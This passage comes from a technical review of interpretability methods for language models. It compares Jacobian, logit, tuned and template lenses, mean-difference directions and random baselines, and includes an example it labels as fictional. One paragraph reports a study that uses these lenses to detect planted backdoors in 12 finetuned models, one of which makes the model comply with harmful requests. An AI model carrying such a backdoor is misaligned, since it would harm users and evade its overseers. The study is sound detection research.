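The value of the Jacobian lens also depended on depth:

| Depth in the model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Mostly noise | Predictions from the bias | Mostly noise |
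| About 38–58% | Few intermediates | Likely output | Starts to show intermediates |
| About 62–92% | Many of the same intermediates as the Jacobian lens | Likely output | Intermediates |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

The more elaborate lens adds the most in the second row. In the upper layers, the logit lens captures much of the same content without extra computation, and Gurnee and colleagues still call it very useful in practice.

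*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) offers a way to see why the early readouts can fail. It writes the direction for token q as

j_q = Σ σ_i ⟨u_i, w_q⟩ v_i,

where w_q is the token's unembedding vector, and σ_i, u_i and v_i come from breaking the average Jacobian into separate input-output channels. Channel i responds to the part of the activation along v_i and has strength σ_i. If only a few channels are strong, every token's direction is mostly a mixture of the same few v_i. The lens then has few independent ways to distinguish one text from another. In the early layers of Claude, the token vectors did lie in a low-dimensional part of the activation space.

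### What produces the gain over the logit lens

The Jacobian lens both corrects for changes in a concept's direction between layers and counts effects on later tokens as well as the current one. Gurnee and colleagues present it mainly as a correction for the changes in direction. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, attributes most of the measured gain to counting effects on later tokens.

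Nanda's evidence comes from a version of the lens that keeps the correction for direction but averages only effects at the same position, leaving out later tokens. It did only slightly better than the logit lens on the six prompt sets, but Gurnee and colleagues report that its readouts were still visibly better in the late-middle layers. The tests may not reflect this because they count an intermediate as found if it appears at any layer, and many intermediates are still present in late layers, where the logit lens works well.

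Nanda uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" to explain why later tokens matter. Models retrieve facts about Jordan at his surname, before the text shows which fact will be needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to come right after "Jordan" but likely to come a few words later, so a lens based only on the next word can easily miss it.

The tuned lens misses intermediates for a different reason. Nanda compares it to a linear regression, which predicts the final activation from everything that tends to accompany the current one. A Jacobian measures the effect of changing the current activation alone. Yet Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, prove that the two slopes can be identical. For activations h with a Gaussian distribution,

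E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹,

where f turns h into the final activation. The left side is the average Jacobian and the right side is the least-squares slope.

The proof treats the final activation as a function of h alone, but in a transformer it also depends on the activations at other positions. Suppose the final value is h + 2c, where c comes from another position, has the same variance as h and a correlation of 0.5 with it. The Jacobian for h is 1, but a regression on h gives 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, because the coefficient includes half the effect of c. The equality is therefore consistent with Nanda's explanation, but it shows that the difference between the methods has to come from other positions, from non-Gaussian activations, or from training the tuned lens on output probabilities instead of final activations.

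Yan and colleagues also tried to separate the lens's next-word predictions from its readout of concepts by including or excluding effects at the same position. This failed because the two abilities improved or declined together. Yan and colleagues report that using only the 10% to 20% of positions with the strongest effects improves the lens considerably. Under the rule for crediting elaborate methods, this filtered version should get credit only for what it adds to the ordinary Jacobian lens.

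### Replications outside Anthropic

With two junior researchers, Nanda repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Their lens used 25 texts of 128 tokens, leaving out the first four tokens of each. They had to write new prompts to suit the model. Their baselines included the logit lens and reading or swapping the final answer instead of the intermediate.

| Prompt set | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
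|---|---|
| Translation | Replicated, for both readouts and swaps |
| Typing errors | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, which Nanda still counts as a success because the test accepted only one answer |
| Multi-step facts | Weak effect; swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed |

The result for multi-step facts shows why the answer is a good baseline. For "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the intermediate is "France" and the answer is "Paris". The direction for "Paris" may be close to the direction for "France" plus a general direction for capitals. If so, swapping "France" for another country also moves the activation towards that country's capital, and the output can change even if the model never uses France as a separate step. In Claude, swapping the intermediate worked much better than swapping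 the answer in the layers where the lens finds intermediates, which is evidence against this explanation for Claude. The explanation is still possible for Qwen. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, and thinks the failures in poetry and arithmetic could come from experimental errors or the weaker model.

An informal replication on GPT-2, by a newcomer to the field, found that the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at almost every layer tested. It used 60 new prompts and measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model was about to output. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the small version (124 million parameters) and at 22 of 23 layers in the medium version (355 million), where the two were practically level at the remaining layer. Increasing the fitting data from 30 to 150 texts didn't change the result. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each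 text improved the Jacobian lens's early-layer ranks about twentyfold, but the logit lens still did far better.

This doesn't contradict the results from Claude, because the Jacobian lens was also the worst next-token predictor there. A second test used the words one to five positions later, which is closer to what the lens is for. In the small model, the Jacobian lens gave those words log probabilities 8 to 9 nats lower than the logit lens did, making them thousands of times less likely. The gap was smaller in the medium model but grew with distance, from 5 nats at one word ahead to more than 7 at five. Log probabilities also penalise a lens whose scores are badly scaled, even when it ranks the right words highly. Neither test covered unspoken intermediates, and GPT-2 is a small, old model on which the logit lens works unusually well. The replication is therefore good evidence against using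 the Jacobian lens to predict GPT-2's output, but weak evidence about its use on larger models.

In that replication, the Jacobian lens began to outscore the simpler lens at seven of 11 layers when only the largest 1% of its matrix entries were kept. But across all 60 prompts, this version produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. Common tokens are often a good guess, so it scored well without reading much from the activation. Counting the distinct top tokens is a quick way to catch this.

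Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on 12 backdoored models by checking how highly each lens ranked a word that names the planted behaviour. They applied the lenses to activation differences, computed as Minder and colleagues had, and to the main directions in which finetuning changed what each layer writes to the residual stream. On activation differences, the Jacobian lens did better for backdoors with a fixed reply or topic, but not for the one that makes the model comply with harmful requests. On the weight-change directions, it improved the word's median rank across layers in ten of the 12 models. It rarely improved the rank when the researchers combined all layers, because it raised the same unrelated words in many layers.

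A refined version, the J++-lens, improved the weight-based results in all 12. It groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and weights the groups by how well they reveal intermediates in practice questions. Those questions are unrelated to backdoors, so the comparison is still fair, but the refined lens needs labelled examples, which the other two don't. The models all come from one 4-billion-parameter base, and the score requires a target word that a real auditor wouldn't know.

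Further comparisons should take little compute. Nanda's team fitted a Jacobian lens to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour on eight GPUs, using four texts. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* supplies lenses for eight open-weight models, so other researchers can compare them with the logit lens without fitting their own.

### When a mean difference does as well

Researchers can also compare a lens with a method that isn't a lens, such as mean activation differences. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively deeper layers. To check these locations, they subtracted the mean activation for prompts in which an intermediate had its true value from the mean for prompts in which it had another value, then added the difference to the activation at one layer. Replacing the 21 changed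 the answer at around 71% of the model's depth, replacing the 42 did so at around 79%, and replacing the 49 worked only in the last few layers. The lens had identified the same bands of layers.

Nanda considers this strong corroboration, because the mean difference doesn't depend on the Jacobian and so is unlikely to share its errors. The evidence covers only one calculation, though. The mean difference can find the layers as well as the lens can, but researchers must already suspect that the model computes 21 and have prompts with other values to compare. The lens can suggest 21 to researchers who don't yet suspect it.

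The same study includes a close relative of the mean difference, the template lens. It covers words of several tokens, such as "photosynthesis", for which the Jacobian lens can only list a fragment. For each word w, a model writes short passages that lead up to the word without using it. The template is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is the average activation at the end of those passages, μ is the average for all words, Σ is the covariance of the activations and λ is a small constant. It is a mean difference, adjusted so that directions in which activations vary a lot count for less.

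On one set of questions with single-token intermediates, the template lens was slightly worse than the Jacobian lens at readouts and modestly better at swaps. On another set, it was better at readouts and worse at swaps. For these words, the Jacobian lens had little or no overall advantage over the template lens, which uses an adjusted mean difference. But the template lens needs a few hundred model runs per word and a vocabulary fixed in advance, and like the tuned lens, it sometimes skips the intermediate and reads out the answer.

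An automated audit in the same study compared the Jacobian lens with more resource-intensive tools. An agent judged 18 claims about what Claude Opus 4.6 was computing in six transcripts, using readouts from the Jacobian lens, a sparse autoencoder or a network trained to describe activations in words. The agent with the Jacobian lens did modestly better than the one with the autoencoder. It did about as well as the one with written descriptions on four of the six transcripts but much worse on the other two, scoring 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9 out of ten. The written descriptions had an advantage because the study that introduced them also supplied the correct answers. All three agents had a readout tool, so the results don't show how many of the claims an agent could have judged from the transcript alone.

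*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts in language models, applied this control to sparse autoencoders. The mean difference was better at detecting whether a text contains a given concept than autoencoder features that had taken far more computation to train. However, the mean difference was computed from labelled examples of each concept, while the autoencoder learned its features without labels. The result is a good reason to use the mean difference when the concept is known and examples are available, but it doesn't test whether an autoencoder can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for.

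## Reading the checks together on one measurement

Researchers who run several checks on one measurement often get results that seem to conflict. The following example and all its figures are fictional.

### An invented case: formal and informal requests

A researcher writes 40 pairs of formal and informal requests, such as "Would you be so kind as to send me the report?" and "Can you send me the report?". For each pair, the researcher subtracts the informal request's activation at the final question mark from the formal request's. The average cosine similarity between the difference vectors is 0.62, which could mean the model has a direction for formality.

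Chance doesn't explain the average cosine of 0.62. When the signs of the differences are flipped at random, the average is usually close to 0, and the highest of 999 flipped versions is 0.16, so p is 0.001. Subtracting a reference set's average activation doesn't change the cosine, because it cancels in every difference.

Length is a more serious alternative explanation, because the formal request has 11 words and the informal one has 6. As a control, the researcher writes 40 pairs in which both requests are informal but one is longer, such as "Can you send me the report about the new office roof?" and "Can you send me the report?". The difference vectors for these pairs have an average cosine of 0.55.

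It is tempting to subtract 0.55 from 0.62 and credit formality with the remaining 0.07. But the 0.55 shows only that lengthening a request has a consistent effect, which could be in a completely different direction. The researcher also needs the average cosine between the formality differences and the length differences. If all difference vectors are equally long, this third figure determines how much of the 0.62 lies along the length direction:

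| Average cosine between formality and length differences | Part of the 0.62 along the length direction | Part left over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.615 |

Simple subtraction is correct only in the first row. In the last row, the control pairs score equally high but explain almost nothing about the formality pairs.

The retrieved neighbours suggest that the first row applies. When the researcher ranks a corpus along the mean difference, long sentences are at one end and short ones at the other, with formal and informal sentences at both. This doesn't rule out a smaller formality component, because sentences vary so much in length that length would dominate the ranking anyway. Ranking only sentences of 11 words would be a better test for formality.

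If the direct comparison gives 0.55, subtracting the control pairs' mean difference from each formality difference reduces the average cosine from 0.62 to about 0.18. This is still slightly too high, because the sampling error in the control mean enters every vector.

Finally, the researcher applies the Jacobian lens and the logit lens to the mean difference. Both list "kindly", "regarding" and "which", so the Jacobian lens adds nothing here. Their agreement also isn't independent confirmation, because both lenses end with the same output step. The words are evidence of formality only if they are missing from the control pairs' readout.

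### What the researcher may still claim

The researcher can report that rewriting these 40 requests changed the activation at the question mark in a consistent way, and that making informal requests longer produced most of the same change. The results don't show whether the model represents formality along this direction, because the remaining similarity could come from formality, from rarer words or from anything else that the controls didn't match.

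Pairs in which the formal request is shorter, such as "Kindly telephone me." and "Hey, can you give me a quick ring later?", could separate formality from length. The formal requests will score lower than the informal ones along the original mean difference if it mostly tracks length, but still score higher if it tracks formality. Computing the mean difference from a set in which the formal request is longer in half the pairs and shorter by the same amount in the other half would largely cancel the effect of length.

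The same reasoning applies to other combinations of results:

| Results | Conclusion they allow |
|---|---|
| The score is no higher than with flipped signs | There is no evidence of a consistent effect, though a weak one may exist |
| The score beats flipped signs, but control pairs score about as high in the same direction | The activations respond to the edit, and most of the response isn't specific to the feature |
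| Control pairs score as high, but in a different direction | Each edit has its own effect, and the controls don't explain the feature's |
| The controls favour the feature, but the neighbours share another theme | The feature may be small compared with that theme, or the controls may have missed the theme; new control pairs can test this |
| The neighbours fit the feature, but the score doesn't beat flipped signs | The theme is unproven, because random directions also produce coherent lists |
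| Two activations are similar until the researcher subtracts a mean from separate texts | The similarity came from what all texts share |
| Two lenses give the same list | The simpler lens is enough |
| Only the elaborate lens lists the concept | The concept is a hypothesis to test on other prompts and by intervention |
| An ordinary probe fails and a minimal-pair probe succeeds | The information is present, but the ordinary probe can't read it from one prompt |
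| A probe does no better on the trained model than on random networks | The property is readable, but there is no evidence that the model learned it |
| A probe succeeds, but replacing the component has no more effect than a random replacement | The information is readable, but its use is not established for that component and position |
| A replacement works only until the researcher removes copies of the input | The model uses the input, and there is no evidence that it uses a computed value |

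The last row describes the result of Merin's copy-controlled replacement on the problems with written solutions.

Counting how many checks a measurement passes is a mistake, because each check tests a different explanation. In the formality case, a result larger than every sign-flipped version is no evidence against length as the explanation. A failed control outweighs any number of passed checks that test other explanations.

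### A small component with a large effect

The 0.07 left over in the formality case could still affect the model's output. The share of variance measures a component's relative size, but the component's effect also depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. For example, if a later layer uses only the first coordinate of (1, 4), that coordinate has all of the effect on that layer but only 1/17 (about 6%) of the vector's squared length.

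Gurnee and colleagues found a similar split in Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). To get a vector for a concept, they gave the model the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and recorded the activation just before its reply. They then subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts.

Like a per-template mean, this centring removes what the prompts share, such as the wording of the request and the model's preparation to answer it. Averaging over 100 concepts also limits each concept's influence on the result.

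Each centred vector was split into a lens part and a remainder. The lens part is the best approximation found by adding positive multiples of 16 of the Jacobian lens's token directions. It accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance.

The researchers compared their effects by asking the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They swapped the chosen item's vector for another item's, such as soccer's for rugby's, at every token position. The new item was never among the model's ten most likely answers before the swap, and the swap succeeded if the new item moved into the top five.

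| Vectors exchanged | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| Lens part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The researchers rescaled every change to the same magnitude, so the gap between 59% and 5% comes from direction rather than size. A part with 6.5% of the variance has only about 25% of the vector's length, while the remainder has 97%. Without rescaling, the remainder would make a change almost four times as large.

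The 59% doesn't measure how much the lens part contributes at its natural size. If success were proportional to length, the lens part's advantage would shrink from about twelvefold to threefold, but swaps may not work this way. A second experiment gives some evidence that size isn't the main reason for the remainder's weak effect. The researchers told the model that they might have implanted a thought, added one part of a concept vector to the prompt's activations, and asked what it noticed. The model named the concept nearly as often with the lens part as with the pure lens directions, but seldom with the remainder, even at several times the strength.

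The remainder's small effect seems to come from later layers converting it into the lens directions. When Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant lens components at their original values throughout the model, the effect fell to zero in the swap experiment and almost to zero in the other experiment.

As in the earlier deletion test, the Jacobian lens has some built-in advantage, because both experiments measure whether the model names a concept. The remainder may matter for other tasks. In another experiment, the model continued a passage in the past tense although "past" never appeared among the top lens tokens. The word did appear when the researchers asked when the events took place. The model used the tense in both cases, so it can still use information that has little effect on what it reports.

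### Replacing emotion in speech models

Peng and Nuchged (2026) used a random subspace as a control in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*, which tested whether five models use all the information they contain about a speaker's emotion. Each model was given a recording and answered with a letter standing for happy, sad, angry or neutral. Across two sets of recordings, the models' answers were right 47% of the time on average, while a linear probe on the activation at the answer token was right 75% of the time.

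The unembedding vectors for the four answer letters span a four-dimensional subspace, called the answer space here. At the last step, only the part of the activation in this subspace directly affects the four letters' scores. A probe trained on the rest of the activation could still identify the emotion of speakers who weren't in its training data. Peng and Nuchged used the four directions most useful to that probe as the outside directions.

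They then used minimal pairs of recordings, in which the same speaker says the same words with a different emotion. At a layer near the end of the model, they replaced part of one recording's activation with the same part of the other's. For the CREMA-D recordings, the answer changed in the following shares of cases:

| Model | Answer space | Outside directions | Random subspace | Whole activation |
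|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 33.5% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 62.8% |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | 11.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 88.3% |
| Phi-4-MM | 7.4% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 27.4% |

Across the ten combinations of model and recordings, replacing the answer space changed the answer 2 to 36 percentage points more often than replacing the random subspace did. Replacing the outside directions changed it at most about 2 points more often than replacing the random subspace. These directions moved the answer significantly towards the other recording's emotion in only one combination.

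A probe could therefore read the emotion from the four directions outside the answer space, but those directions had little effect on the answer at that layer. The remaining layers can still respond to other parts of the activation outside the answer space, since replacing the whole activation changed the answer more often than replacing the answer space alone in every combination. The four directions were the ones most useful to a probe, which may not be the ones most useful to the model.

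The effect also depends on the layer. In Qwen2-Audio, the outside directions had their largest effect at layer 20, where they moved the answer towards the other recording's emotion about 1.4 points more often than the random subspace did. The answer space did no better there. By layer 31, the difference from the random subspace was 0.6 points for the outside directions and 50 for the answer space. A researcher who tested only layer 31 would have missed most of the outside directions' small influence. The evidence is limited to acted English speech, and four of the five models are built on Qwen language models.

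### Why random baselines must match in rank and size

A random subspace is a fair comparison only if it has the same number of dimensions (the same rank) as the candidate subspace. Suppose the difference between two activations is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. Replacing four random dimensions then moves the activation by √(4/4,096), or about 3% of the full difference, while replacing 400 moves it by 31%. A 400-dimensional candidate could easily have a larger effect than a four-dimensional random subspace just because it has more dimensions.

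Probes have the same problem, because more dimensions give them more information to use. Peng and Nuchged compared probes on different subspaces, all with three dimensions. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, but probes on random subspaces did far better, averaging 87% on CREMA-D in Audio-Flamingo-3. The 94% for the selected outside directions was therefore much less impressive than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

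Results from a single random subspace can also be misleading. For these probes, the researchers drew 20 random subspaces, and accuracy in Qwen2-Audio ranged from 51% to 72% across the draws. For Phi-4-MM, the answer space beat the average draw by 2.2 points, and the confidence interval over speakers excluded zero, but it beat only 17 of the 20 individual draws. The replacement experiments used only one random subspace for each test, so they don't show this spread.

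Replacing two subspaces of equal rank can make changes of different sizes. A subspace selected for emotion usually contains more of the difference between two emotional recordings than a random one does, so replacing it makes a larger change, and the size of that change alone could explain the effect. In Qwen2-Audio on CREMA-D, the outside directions are a better control than the random subspace. Replacing them made a change 2.2 times as large as replacing the answer space did, but altered far fewer answers, so size doesn't explain the answer space's effect. In Qwen2.5-Omni, replacing the outside directions made a change only 40% as large as replacing the answer space did, so size could explain part of the difference between their effects.

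A test of the formality direction would need the same care. If all 40 difference vectors have length 1, their mean has a length of about 0.79. To make a random direction from the same pairs, the researcher can flip the signs of exactly 20 differences before averaging, which cancels the part they share. The result has a length of about 0.10, so the researcher has to stretch it about eightfold to match the mean before adding each vector to the model's activations. If the split were uneven, some of the shared direction would remain, and stretching would magnify it.

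### Sensitivity along mean differences

Even a random direction of the right size can be too weak a control if activations rarely vary along it. In an interim Apollo Research report, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found that GPT-2's output barely responds to small changes in an activation. Changes along the difference between two real activations began to affect the output at a smaller size than changes in a random direction. A mean difference also comes from real activations, so it could beat a random direction for that reason alone.

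The choice of baseline has already changed one conclusion. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that replacing GPT-2's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions did not disturb its predictions abnormally when compared with an improved random baseline. The disturbance had seemed abnormally large before the baseline was improved.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a stricter baseline for mean differences. They averaged 30 differences between randomly paired activations from web texts. These random differences vary in the same dimensions as real activations but have no consistent meaning. To equalise size, they rotated the activation a towards each direction by an angle α without changing its length:

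a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ d_⊥ / ‖d_⊥‖,

where d_⊥ is the part of the direction at right angles to a. They made this change at layer 2 and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer.

The main test compares single directions with mixtures. If the model treats directions such as gender and wealth specially, it should respond less readily to an equal mixture of the two. An exponent p measures this difference. At p = 2, the mixture works as well as either direction alone, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each. At higher values, it takes a larger change along the mixture to produce the same response.

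| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Average p | Extra change needed for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Mean differences | 2.42 | 6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 2.28 | 4% |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 1% |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 0.5% |

The last column follows from their formula for two directions with equal sensitivity, with size measured by sin(α). The effect is small but consistent. The 95% confidence interval for mean differences (2.29 to 2.62) is well above the one for random differences (2.00 to 2.10). Mean differences also had average exponents above 2 in five other models. When the researchers rotated the mean differences towards random directions, p gradually fell to 2.

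An exponent p above 2 doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest p and found some that didn't otherwise behave like features. Random differences also lack both a consistent meaning and a consistent edit. The gender pairs include "He ran home" and "She ran home", so the model could be especially sensitive to a familiar change of word. A mean difference from control pairs would have a consistent edit without the chosen feature. The formality direction could be checked by rotating activations by the same angle towards the length pairs' mean difference and comparing the responses.
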